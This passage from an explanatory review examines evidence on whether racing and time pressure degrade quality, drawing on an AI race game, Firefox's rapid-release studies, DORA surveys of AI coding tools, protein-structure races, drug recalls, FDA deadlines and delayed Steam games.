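In the experiments on time pressure, the researchers decided how much hurry there would be. A racing firm decides for itself how much care to give up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied that choice in an online game. Pairs of players took the role of companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small payment in units worth two pence each:

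| Player's choice | Payment if rival chooses Safe | Payment if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

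From the second round onwards, the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The payoffs help to explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90% version, that single choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units. If both players choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7 units in the 90% version. In the 10% version each can expect 61, slightly more than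 if both had always chosen Safe, so choosing Unsafe there was hardly reckless.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed statistical model, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was only just statistically significant, and a similar model that left out first-round choices gave a smaller effect that was not significant. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the most detailed model's estimates imply that each step of lead raised the odds by about 23%. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

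Comparing leaders with laggards is also difficult because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders may therefore have been bolder to begin with, which could hide some of the effect of falling behind.

The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice better than the players' positions did. For a player who was roughly level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players may have been matching each other's risks. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

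The experiment also can't show that racing makes people less careful, because everyone in it was racing. The researchers varied only the maximum risk, and they ran the three versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

### A game with and without a rival

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) did include people who had no rival. The 260 participants, all students at Arizona State University, each saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and had to guess whether most were yellow or blue. In the basic version, players could uncover one tile per second and guess whenever they liked. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

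Players without a rival had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could, so even they had some reason to be quick. The others competed against the recorded guesses of an earlier player who had no rival. If that player had already guessed a grid correctly, a later guess at the same grid scored nothing.

Players with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and were 7 percentage points less likely to be right. Guessing sooner wasn't necessarily a mistake. In a mathematical model of the game, the best response to a patient rival was usually to guess slightly earlier, and Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that players with rivals earned less for their time.

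Competition might also make people work harder, which would let them finish sooner without gathering less evidence. To test this, half of the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. Those with a rival solved the problems no faster, although the experiment couldn't rule out a small improvement. They again uncovered fewer tiles, 3.1 in this case, and lost just as much accuracy. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early may have taken less effort than doing arithmetic faster. Other experiments have found that competition increases effort, typically when participants had only one task and no easier way to win.

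Assignment to a rival wasn't fully random, because some people had to play alone first to provide rivals for the others. But participants didn't choose their own condition, and a journal had accepted the hypotheses and methods before the main experiment began. That makes this result more reliable than the patterns in the AI race game.

It also agrees with other work, including the survey experiment in which scientists who expected more competition made fewer quality checks. In *Rivals in the dark*, people choosing between uncertain options searched far less when a competitor could take the better one first. In the paper's simulations, searching very little was a good strategy when competitors were likely to choose quickly or when their search time was unknown. A company that knows nothing about its rival's launch date may therefore cut its testing even if the rival is far from ready.

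### What applies to companies

The tile game gives good evidence that a rival can cause people to act on less information, but very little evidence about how much testing a company would give up. A student loses one point for a wrong guess, the same amount a correct guess earns. A company whose product leaks its customers' medical records may face lawsuits and lose customers for years, so it has more reason to be careful than the student does.

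Developers, however, can patch software after release, which reduces the penalty for releasing early. Players in the tile game couldn't correct a wrong guess. The recorded players also couldn't speed up in response, as a real rival might.

Colleagues might catch some of what a hurried developer misses, but their checks also need time. Kuutila and colleagues cite a survey of 226 people about software reviews, in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. They also cite a study of 31 developers at four companies who tended to stop programming in pairs as a release approached, because they thought they would get more done alone. If a race weakens these checks as well as the work, experiments on people working alone could underestimate the damage.

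The effects of time pressure also depend on how long it lasts. Mäntylä and colleagues found no loss of motivation, but their students worked for only about an hour, with almost nothing at stake. They advise against long periods of pressure, which other studies link to burnout.

Company data cover longer periods than experiments but offer less control over other causes. One study of distributed software projects in Kuutila and colleagues' review measured time pressure by how unevenly work was spread across the months. Its model predicted 47% more defects at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. Some of that difference may come from poor management, which could cause both uneven work and defects. Another company tried scheduling a period without assigned tasks after several weeks of work, so that teams could deal with unexpected problems. Those teams met their release dates more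 reliably, which suggests that some slack in the schedule need not make a product late.

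## What happened when software was released more often

A shorter release cycle can shrink the task along with the time, unlike the experiments on time pressure, in which people had less time to do the same task. A team that releases every six weeks instead of once a year needs to put only about a ninth as much work into each version.

The best-studied example is Firefox. Up to Firefox 4 in March 2011, Mozilla released a major version roughly once a year, followed by minor updates that mostly fixed defects. After Firefox 5 in June 2011, it released a major version every six weeks, partly because of competition from Chrome.

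The four channels, each with about ten times as many users as the one before, also let Mozilla hold features back. Developers added new features to the first channel, Nightly, as soon as the features were ready. The version then moved to Aurora, where Mozilla switched off any feature that needed more work. Only features that managers had scheduled for the next release went on to Beta, and then the version went to everyone. Mozilla always had four versions in progress, one in each channel.

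### Why a fixed date need not mean haste

Suppose a company has promised ten features by June 1, and in May it realizes that two will be late. If it can't move the date or drop the features, it can save time only by doing worse work or less testing. If it has promised only the date, it can release eight features on June 1 and leave the other two for the next version.

A company has less reason to release an unfinished feature when the next version is due soon. For example, a feature might earn $10,000 a month but cost $40,000 in repairs and lost customers if released unfinished. A company with yearly releases would lose $120,000 by holding the feature back, so it would release it unfinished. If it released every six weeks, the delay would cost only about $14,000, and it would wait.

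Two Mozilla engineers told Khomh and colleagues that under the old schedule, a feature that missed a release could wait 12 to 18 months for the next one. They said that with a new version always coming soon, developers had less reason to cram in unfinished work, and it was easier to switch a feature off when testing showed a problem. Ruderman (2011), in *Rapid releases and security*, wrote that holding back a Mozilla feature because of a security concern caused less controversy when the delay was only six weeks. Security reviews were also spread more evenly through the year, so the team no longer faced twenty in one month.

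This approach works only for features that developers can leave out. A company can't easily switch off half of a redesign that touches every part of a program. The approach also works less well if a rival determines what a version has to contain. If Mozilla had decided that it must match a particular Chrome feature by spring, it would again have had to deliver a fixed feature by a fixed date, however often it released.

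Mozilla switched to rapid releases in a hurry. One of the engineers recalled that the first few were painful, because Mozilla had put the automation together quickly and staff had little time to prepare.

### Defects, crashes and fixes

Khomh and colleagues compared 25 versions from the old schedule with 11 from the new one, using data from January 2010 to December 2011. They counted the defects linked to users' crash reports and adjusted for how long each version was current. The differences between the schedules in defects (p = 0.3) and in crashes per day (p = 0.73) were both small enough to be due to chance.

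This is weaker support for rapid release than it seems. With only 11 rapid versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Also, 23 of the 25 older versions were minor updates, which had about as much new code as a major version on the new schedule. The study therefore mostly compared small older versions with small rapid ones, and it included only two of the large releases that the new schedule replaced.

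Firefox did crash sooner after people opened it. The median crash came after about 660 seconds of use in the older versions and 360 seconds in the rapid ones, a statistically significant difference. Khomh and colleagues suspected that defects could appear when developers merged code from the roughly 30 lines of development Mozilla had active at once. But one of the engineers linked the shorter time to a crash to changes in Firefox 4, which was still on the old schedule.

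The measure can also get worse when the browser improves, because it covers only sessions that end in a crash. Suppose a browser crashes five times within minutes of opening and six times after hours of use, when it runs out of memory. The median time to a crash is then hours. If developers fix the memory problem, only the five early crashes remain, so the median falls to minutes even though the browser crashes less than half as often. Mozilla did begin a large project to reduce memory use after Firefox 4. But crashes per day didn't clearly fall, so this is at best part of the explanation.

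The median time to fix a defect after release fell from 16 days to 6, but developers fixed a smaller share of the defects. Almost all of the older versions had at least half of their reported defects fixed, while none of the rapid-release versions did.

Leaving hard defects unfixed can make repairs look faster. If five defects would take 2, 4, 16, 40 and 60 days to fix, the median is 16 days, but it falls to 4 days if developers never fix the two hardest. One of the engineers said that Mozilla now pushed harder defects to later releases, which would have this effect. The other suggested that Mozilla had become worse at sorting reports, or received more of them because it had more test users. The average number of defects reported per day before release rose from 2.6 to 10.7, but the median hardly changed, so a few versions probably account for most of the increase.

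Faster fixes are also less useful if they don't last. *Do Rapid Releases Affect Bug Reopening?* (Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt, 2014) examined how often Mozilla developers reopened bugs they had marked as fixed. The rate was about 7% higher for rapidly released versions. But the researchers tried to answer the question three times, each with a different level of understanding of Mozilla's release process, and got contradictory results. A 7% difference is too small to rely on when it can depend on how well the researchers understand the process.

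### Fewer testers and a narrower range of tests

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, examined testing before release rather than crashes after it. They analysed 312,502 test runs recorded in a Mozilla system between June 2006 and June 2012. Most of the tests were manual and open to volunteers. In a typical test, the tester visited two websites, clicked Back twice and then Forward twice, and checked that the right pages appeared.

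The median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127 under the new schedule, but the tests covered less. Testers used almost 1,100 different test cases on the Firefox 4 series, about 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. A Mozilla engineer told Mäntylä and colleagues that the company had concentrated on areas prone to failure and spent less effort checking that older features still worked. The engineer considered this a strength because the team could examine a few risky areas in depth.

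The number of testers fell even more sharply. About 1,900 people tested the Firefox 4 series, while the most heavily tested rapid-release version had 34 testers. In total, 6,010 people tested versions on the old schedule and 105 tested versions on the new one, though the first period was several years longer. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate.

These figures exaggerate the decline, because Mozilla was also automating some tests outside this system. The engineer said that this automation had increased coverage of different languages. But automation doesn't replace the variety of machines and habits that thousands of volunteers bring. The engineer admitted that Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

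In the earlier experiment on manual testing, several hurried people working separately found more defects than one unhurried person for the same total effort. Mozilla instead moved to fewer testers, each running more tests. Frequent release doesn't require fewer testers, but it makes volunteers harder to keep because they have to start again every few weeks.

### How long users waited for finished work

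The main promise of frequent release is that users get improvements sooner. Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, tested this on 72,114 Firefox issues, which included defects, improvements and new features. They split the life of each issue into three stages:

| Median number of days | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| From report to assigning a developer | 18 | 11 |
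| From assignment to fix | 9 | 6 |
| From fix to release | 54 | 104 |

With more frequent releases, developers finished sooner, but the finished work waited 50 days longer to reach users. The total time over all three stages was almost the same on both schedules, though it became much more predictable with frequent releases. Its typical distance from the median fell from 154 days to 29.

Most of the longer wait probably comes from the channels themselves, which let growing groups of users try a change before it reaches everyone. According to Ruderman, a change normally took 12 to 18 weeks to get from the shared code to users, depending on when in the six-week cycle it arrived. The middle of that range is 105 days, almost exactly the median that da Costa and colleagues found. They had earlier found that 98% of finished issues in rapid versions of Firefox missed at least one release, which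 is nearly unavoidable when each change has to spend at least 12 weeks in testing and a new version comes out every six weeks.

Because of its minor updates, Firefox's old schedule also produced releases about as often as the new one. The median gap between releases, major and minor, was 40 days on the old schedule and 42 on the new one. But when da Costa and colleagues compared rapid releases with only the old major versions, the rapid releases delivered finished work sooner. New features now arrived at the same pace as repairs, instead of accumulating for a year.

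Da Costa and colleagues also found some evidence that the content of a release was flexible. On the new schedule, issues that developers finished late in a cycle were more likely to miss the next release, whereas on the old schedule an issue's place in the project's whole backlog mattered more.

### Security flaws in new and old code

Most of these studies compare Firefox before 2011 with Firefox afterwards, so anything else that changed could explain the results. *Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compares two kinds of Firefox that existed at the same time. Starting with Firefox 10, Mozilla offered organisations an extended-support version, which received important security patches for about a year but no new features. The study compares Firefox 10 to 20 with the extended-support versions of Firefox 10 and 17.

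Over the same period, the rapid versions had 465 disclosed vulnerabilities and the extended-support versions had 420, all of which also affected the rapid versions. The difference is surprisingly small, given that each new rapid version added about 290,000 lines of code on average and each extended-support update added about 4,700. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that affected only the rapid versions, just five became known while the version that introduced them was still current.

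However, the extended-support version of Firefox 17 was a copy of the ordinary Firefox 17, so it contained everything Mozilla had written on the rapid schedule up to that point. The comparison therefore tests only the code added since the last copy was made, and that code was always less than a year old. The data also end in spring 2013, and flaws in recent code may have been found later.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and that Mozilla often replaced the code before they had done so. That would benefit users, but it would also make a low vulnerability count weak evidence that the new code had few flaws. Across the whole browser, the average number of vulnerabilities disclosed every six weeks rose from 22 before the switch to 30 afterwards. Most were in older code, and six-week counts ranged from zero to more than 70, so the increase is poor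 evidence against rapid release.

Frequent releases can also bring protections that are hard to add to old versions. Ruderman's example is Firefox 3.6, which changed how the browser handled memory and made many crashes in its page-layout code impossible to exploit. Mozilla was also the first browser maker to write a patch for a flaw that let websites discover which pages a person had visited, but several competitors got their own patches to users first because Firefox's release cycle was so long. However, Mozilla tested security patches in public code, which could give attackers a clue before the repair reached users.

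The five Firefox studies all concern one company's switch to rapid release, so they are not independent tests. Together they make it unlikely that the switch caused a large rise in crashes or disclosed vulnerabilities. They don't rule out a moderate loss of quality, and they give some reason to worry about hard defects and problems with unusual combinations of hardware and software, which a small team with a short list of tests is likely to miss.

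### Surveys of software teams

Surveys cover far more organisations than the Firefox studies do, but they depend on what people say about their own work. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on nearly 5,000 responses collected in June and July 2025. Besides the three measures of speed described earlier, it has two measures of instability, which are the change failure rate and the share of deployments that a team had to make because of an incident.

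DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups. Two groups, with about 40% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between the two is a myth. One of its supporting examples is contradictory, because DORA uses a group called "high impact, low cadence" to show that speed without stability is dangerous but describes the same group as slow to deliver.

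The larger problem is that comparing teams can't show what happens when one team speeds up. Suppose a skilled team releases daily and 5% of its changes fail, while a struggling team releases monthly and 20% fail. The faster team is more stable, perhaps because it has better automated tests. If it starts releasing hourly and its failure rate rises to 8%, it has traded some stability for speed. But it is still faster and more stable than the other team, so in a survey it would look like evidence that there is no trade-off. DORA's data show that a team can be both fast and reliable, but not that a team can speed up without becoming less reliable.

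DORA's findings on AI coding tools suggest that faster delivery sometimes comes with less stability. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery speed and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, greater use of AI was associated with higher speed, but still with more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed had improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

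Fast repair could in principle make the extra instability harmless. DORA checked whether unstable delivery did less damage where people used more AI, and found no sign that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

These are comparisons between people who gave different survey answers, and DORA warns against reading them as cause and effect. Its measure of AI adoption combines how often people use AI with how much they rely on it and trust its output. That trust could affect how people judge their own results. DORA cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers using early-2025 AI tools were 19% slower but believed they had been 20% more efficient.

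That kind of bias would probably make AI look better than it is. In the same survey, 59% of respondents said that AI had improved their code, and only 10% said that it had made their code worse. Yet people who trusted and used AI more still reported less stable delivery. Because this finding goes against their favorable view of AI, it is somewhat more believable than their reports of higher productivity.

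The figures for 2026 are less reliable. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a DORA report on the return on AI investment, says that incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet the post says that teams were completing more work. The figures probably come from different groups or use different definitions. The post also gives a much smaller increase from DORA's model, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI.

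### What company records add

Records that software tools make automatically avoid the errors people make in judging their own work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

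The average developer at one company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A study compared developers' output before and after they began using AI with their colleagues' output in the same months. Its main estimate attributes a 46% increase in output to AI use, though the company didn't assign the tools at random and some other methods gave smaller effects. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

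Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and about the same share needed a fix after merging. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of reversals roughly tripled. Whether users were worse off depends on how many of the reversed changes reached them and how much harm those changes did.

Developers also have to notice a defect before they can reverse the change that caused it, and human review became less common. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or some defects may have gone unnoticed. Reversals alone don't show which happened, and He and colleagues describe their quality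 measures as coarse.

He and colleagues also found that when developers used AI as heavily as they did in April 2026, the number of pull requests that fixed defects was 2.6 times as high, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. AI may have helped developers work through old defects, or it may have created new ones, and the researchers had no data from the company's defect tracker to settle this. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a wave of new defects.

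The results of He and colleagues don't contradict DORA's. DORA's survey covers failures in live service, while the company's logs show how often developers reversed code changes, and a team may respond to a failure by writing a new fix instead. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI. It put no limit on the use of its AI tools, and most of the gain came in code repositories created since 2022. Companies with older systems and weaker automated tests could easily have had more trouble. The logs are better evidence than a survey of whether developers reversed a larger share of their changes, but they don't refute the correlation DORA found between AI use and less stable live services.

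In both studies, "speed" means how quickly code moves through a company, and users may see much less of any speedup. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on their use of AI, and matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Developers saved 40% more changes (commits) with tools that only completed lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% once they also had interactive coding agents, and 180% with agents that worked on their own.

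Most of this extra work didn't turn into releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. They think human work, which AI can't easily replace, limits the later stages. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release contains about 2.2 times as many commits. The true figure could be lower, because some of the new commits belong to projects that never release anything, and AI may encourage people to commit their work more often. But much of AI's effect so far may have been to make releases bigger rather than more frequent, which is the reverse of what Mozilla did. A bigger release gives testers more to check at once and makes it harder to find the change that caused a failure, which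 could explain some of the instability that DORA's respondents report.

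## Studies of competition, product quality and recalls

The studies of release cycles compare a company with its own past or one team with another, so they can't show how competition affects quality. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare products or projects that are alike except that some face more competition. Research in biology has come closest to this comparison. The evidence from product markets is weaker, and much of it is about something other than racing.

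### The race to solve protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a complicated shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A team in a hurry can settle for a mediocre crystal or stop adjusting the model too soon. The team then deposits the finished model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

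Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's quality scores into one index. One score shows how much detail the X-ray data contain, like the resolution of a photograph. Another measures how well the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientists set aside when building it. The third shows how often the protein chain bends at unrealistic angles. The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so a team can't inflate them. Unlike counts of software defects, the scores also don't depend on the number of users.

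Hill and Stein also had to measure how appealing each protein looked before anyone started work. They predicted how highly cited each paper would be from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of papers already written about it. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but actual citations were unsuitable because a well-made structure might earn more of them.

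About 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted appeal ended up in a recorded race, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the more appealing proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the model. The models of these proteins were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the drop from the median to the 24th percentile.

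When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the more appealing ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations worse, which suggests that the gap does not arise only because careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. In this comparison, the difference in finishing times shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Comparing other scientists with the publicly funded groups, which cared less about publishing first, gives a better estimate of how much of the drop competition caused. The publicly funded groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, versus more than 80% for the other scientists. For the least appealing proteins, both produced structures of similar quality. As appeal rose, the publicly funded groups took slightly longer, while the other scientists took less time, and the other scientists' quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations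 more. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate of competition's effect, since the publicly funded groups may have cared a little about being first too.

They also found that structures in a recorded race scored almost exactly the same as those that weren't, which seems to contradict all this. The likely reason is that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist. In the survey, structural biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57% for a project bound for a mid-level journal and 72% for a top journal. These figures are far higher than the share of structures in recorded races, though the records include only races in which the losing team had nearly finished.

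Suppose a software company cuts a month of testing because it expects a rival to launch in May, but the rival doesn't launch until December. A study that identified races by how close together products launched would not count this as one. It could find no link between racing and defects even if fear of rivals had caused many of them.

In the survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that there was probably no rival expected to take 17. But the group told of a likely rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six planned quality checks, with larger drops of 5% to 10% for more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists gave similar results in most fields, though only about 8% of those contacted replied. The answers were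 about imaginary projects, and respondents may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

### What it cost to repair rushed structures

Other teams later deposited better versions of many proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that this closed about 75% of the gap between the competing scientists' original structures and what the publicly funded groups would have produced. Most of the damage was therefore temporary, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

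The delay could matter to drug designers, who need a fairly detailed structure. About 35% of the competing scientists' original structures fell short of a commonly cited resolution threshold.

The repairs were also expensive, because improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a scientist can produce a good structure in a year or a poor one in six months. If she rushes and someone else then spends a year producing the good one, the good structure has taken 18 months of work instead of 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The range is wide partly because it is hard to tell which repeated structures were meant as repairs. There are about 19,000 under the strictest definition and about 55,000 under the loosest. Even the lower figure probably includes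 some structures that scientists would have redone anyway as their equipment improved.

Some rushed work is much easier to complete. Around 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had published half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the remaining species without repeating any of his work. Most software patches are similar, since a developer can correct a few lines and leave the rest alone. But a badly chosen database design is more like the protein crystal, because fixing it may mean rebuilding everything on top of it.

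Hill and Stein name several conditions for their results to apply to other fields. People have to agree on which projects are valuable, finishing second has to be a disadvantage, and extra time has to improve quality fairly reliably. Software companies often meet the first two conditions. They meet the last only if they spend the extra time testing and fixing bugs instead of adding features.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom that ended races early. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually stopped competing to solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now promise to treat papers that came second like those that came first, which reduces the reward for rushing.

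### Generic drugs and price competition

A generic drug is a copy of an existing drug. Its maker has to show that the copy is equivalent to the original but doesn't have to repeat the clinical trials. The maker can't change what is in the drug, but it has a lot of freedom in how it runs the factory, including how thoroughly it trains its workers.

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) found that drugs with more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults. The study measured competition with a list of approved drugs published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covered 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

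Recalls for faults that could kill or injure patients became more common as competition increased, while recalls for minor problems, such as small labelling errors, became less common. Managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug, but more choice about recalling one with a misprinted label. Roddel reports that the researchers suggested competitive pressure leads some companies to keep quiet about minor faults.

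This pattern makes it less likely that popularity explains the result by attracting both more manufacturers and more complaints to a drug, because more complaints should lead to more recalls of every kind, including minor ones. The pattern also shows why a total count of recalls can mislead. If competition led to ten more serious recalls and ten fewer minor ones, the total would stay the same while patients were worse off.

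But the study is poor evidence about racing. Ball and colleagues think competition leads companies to relax their standards during manufacturing, which can happen years after a drug's launch. If a company rushed its launch, most of its recalls should come early, with fewer once it has fixed its manufacturing problems. If it is cutting costs to survive a price war, recalls should continue or become more frequent. Comparing recalls in a drug's first year with those in its fifth would help show whether haste or cost-cutting is responsible. Until someone does that, cost-cutting seems the better explanation.

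A software company can cut costs in the same way, for example by laying off half its testers after a competitor lowers its prices. Its products might then become less reliable even if it never changed a release date.

### A rival's recall and the next launch

Medical devices provide more direct evidence that companies time product releases in response to events at rival companies. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) combined FDA records of device approvals and recalls from 2003 to 2015. Companies took longer to release their next device after recalling one of their own, but released their next small improvement sooner after a competitor's recall. They did so even when the competitor's recalled device was a different product in the same medical specialty.

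The device maker Guidant recalled several implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, after patients died in 2005. It didn't submit another new model for approval for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession soon after the recall.

The faster launches involved devices similar to ones already on sale, which usually don't need clinical trials. Such devices are more like software updates than entirely new devices are. But Medtronic and St. Jude were taking advantage of a weakened rival, which is different from racing because a company fears a strong one. A recall can also reveal a flaw that competing devices share, in which case their makers may be hurrying out safer versions. The finding shows that companies can change their release timing in response to rivals, but it doesn't show that the hurried devices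 were worse.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA faces time pressure from its review deadlines but has no rival to race. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide by set dates. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

That year, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning about a severe risk. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Daniel Carpenter admitted omitting four or five of these warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals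 Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 14% | 3% |
| Revised analysis | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if small errors in approval dates had put three of the 13 in the wrong group, the correct rates would have been 12% and 6%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

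The FDA's database had different approval times from Carpenter's, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official argued the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the revised analysis, only 28% of drugs were approved in that period, so either the records or the definitions of "just before" must have differed greatly.

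Further analysis did not settle the dispute. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data from a longer period and more measures of harm. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these approvals led to more safety problems. They suggested that final discussions about labels and risk management might suffer most. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounders. After they corrected both, the relationship was no longer robust or statistically significant. Neither side was entirely neutral, since Carpenter was defending his earlier work and Nardinelli had answered it in 2008 as an FDA economist.

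Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around deadlines that no law had set. They showed that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including more deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. These dates are unrelated to the American fee agreement, so the dispute over Carpenter's data doesn't affect these findings. But regulators may choose which applications to clear before Christmas, and those drugs may differ from the rest.

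The same problem affects the official deadlines. A reviewer might approve a straightforward drug in the seventh month and argue over a doubtful one until the tenth. The drugs approved just before the deadline would then be riskier even if nobody had rushed. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as risky.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that deadlines harm some reviews, but they don't reliably show how much. Deadlines also get effective drugs to patients sooner, a benefit that a count of safety problems leaves out.

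An FDA review is similar to final testing before a fixed software release date, because someone has to judge a finished product by a deadline. But nobody can patch a drug that damages the liver, so regulators can only warn doctors about it or take it off the market.

### Video games that missed their release dates

A study of delayed video games seems to suggest that delays do not improve products, although they should if racing makes products worse. *An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam* (Grewal, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined 23,485 games on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Developers had delayed 48% of them, usually once, and the median delay was 14 days. Players rated the delayed games slightly lower than those released on time.

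The difference in ratings was tiny. In most genres, a randomly chosen on-time game had a better rating than a randomly chosen delayed one about 53% of the time, ignoring ties. For games that developers had sold unfinished before the full release, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These figures can't show that delay is useless, because developers are more likely to delay a game that is in trouble. Suppose half of all games are going well and would get 80% positive reviews if released on time. The other half are full of defects and would get 60%. Their developers delay them and fix most of the defects, and the games get 78%. The delayed games still have lower ratings than the on-time ones, even though the delay raised their ratings by 18 points. A fair test would compare delayed games with troubled games that developers couldn't delay, perhaps because of a contract.

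Many of the delays probably had nothing to do with quality. Until August 2019, developers could change their release dates freely, and some did so repeatedly to stay on Steam's lists of upcoming games. Grewal and colleagues found 149 games with at least ten delays, all released before Steam's owner began requiring approval for changes. A two-week delay is also too short to fix a badly broken game, and only 1,546 games were more than three months late. Player ratings are also a poor measure of defects, because people may recommend a buggy game that is fun.

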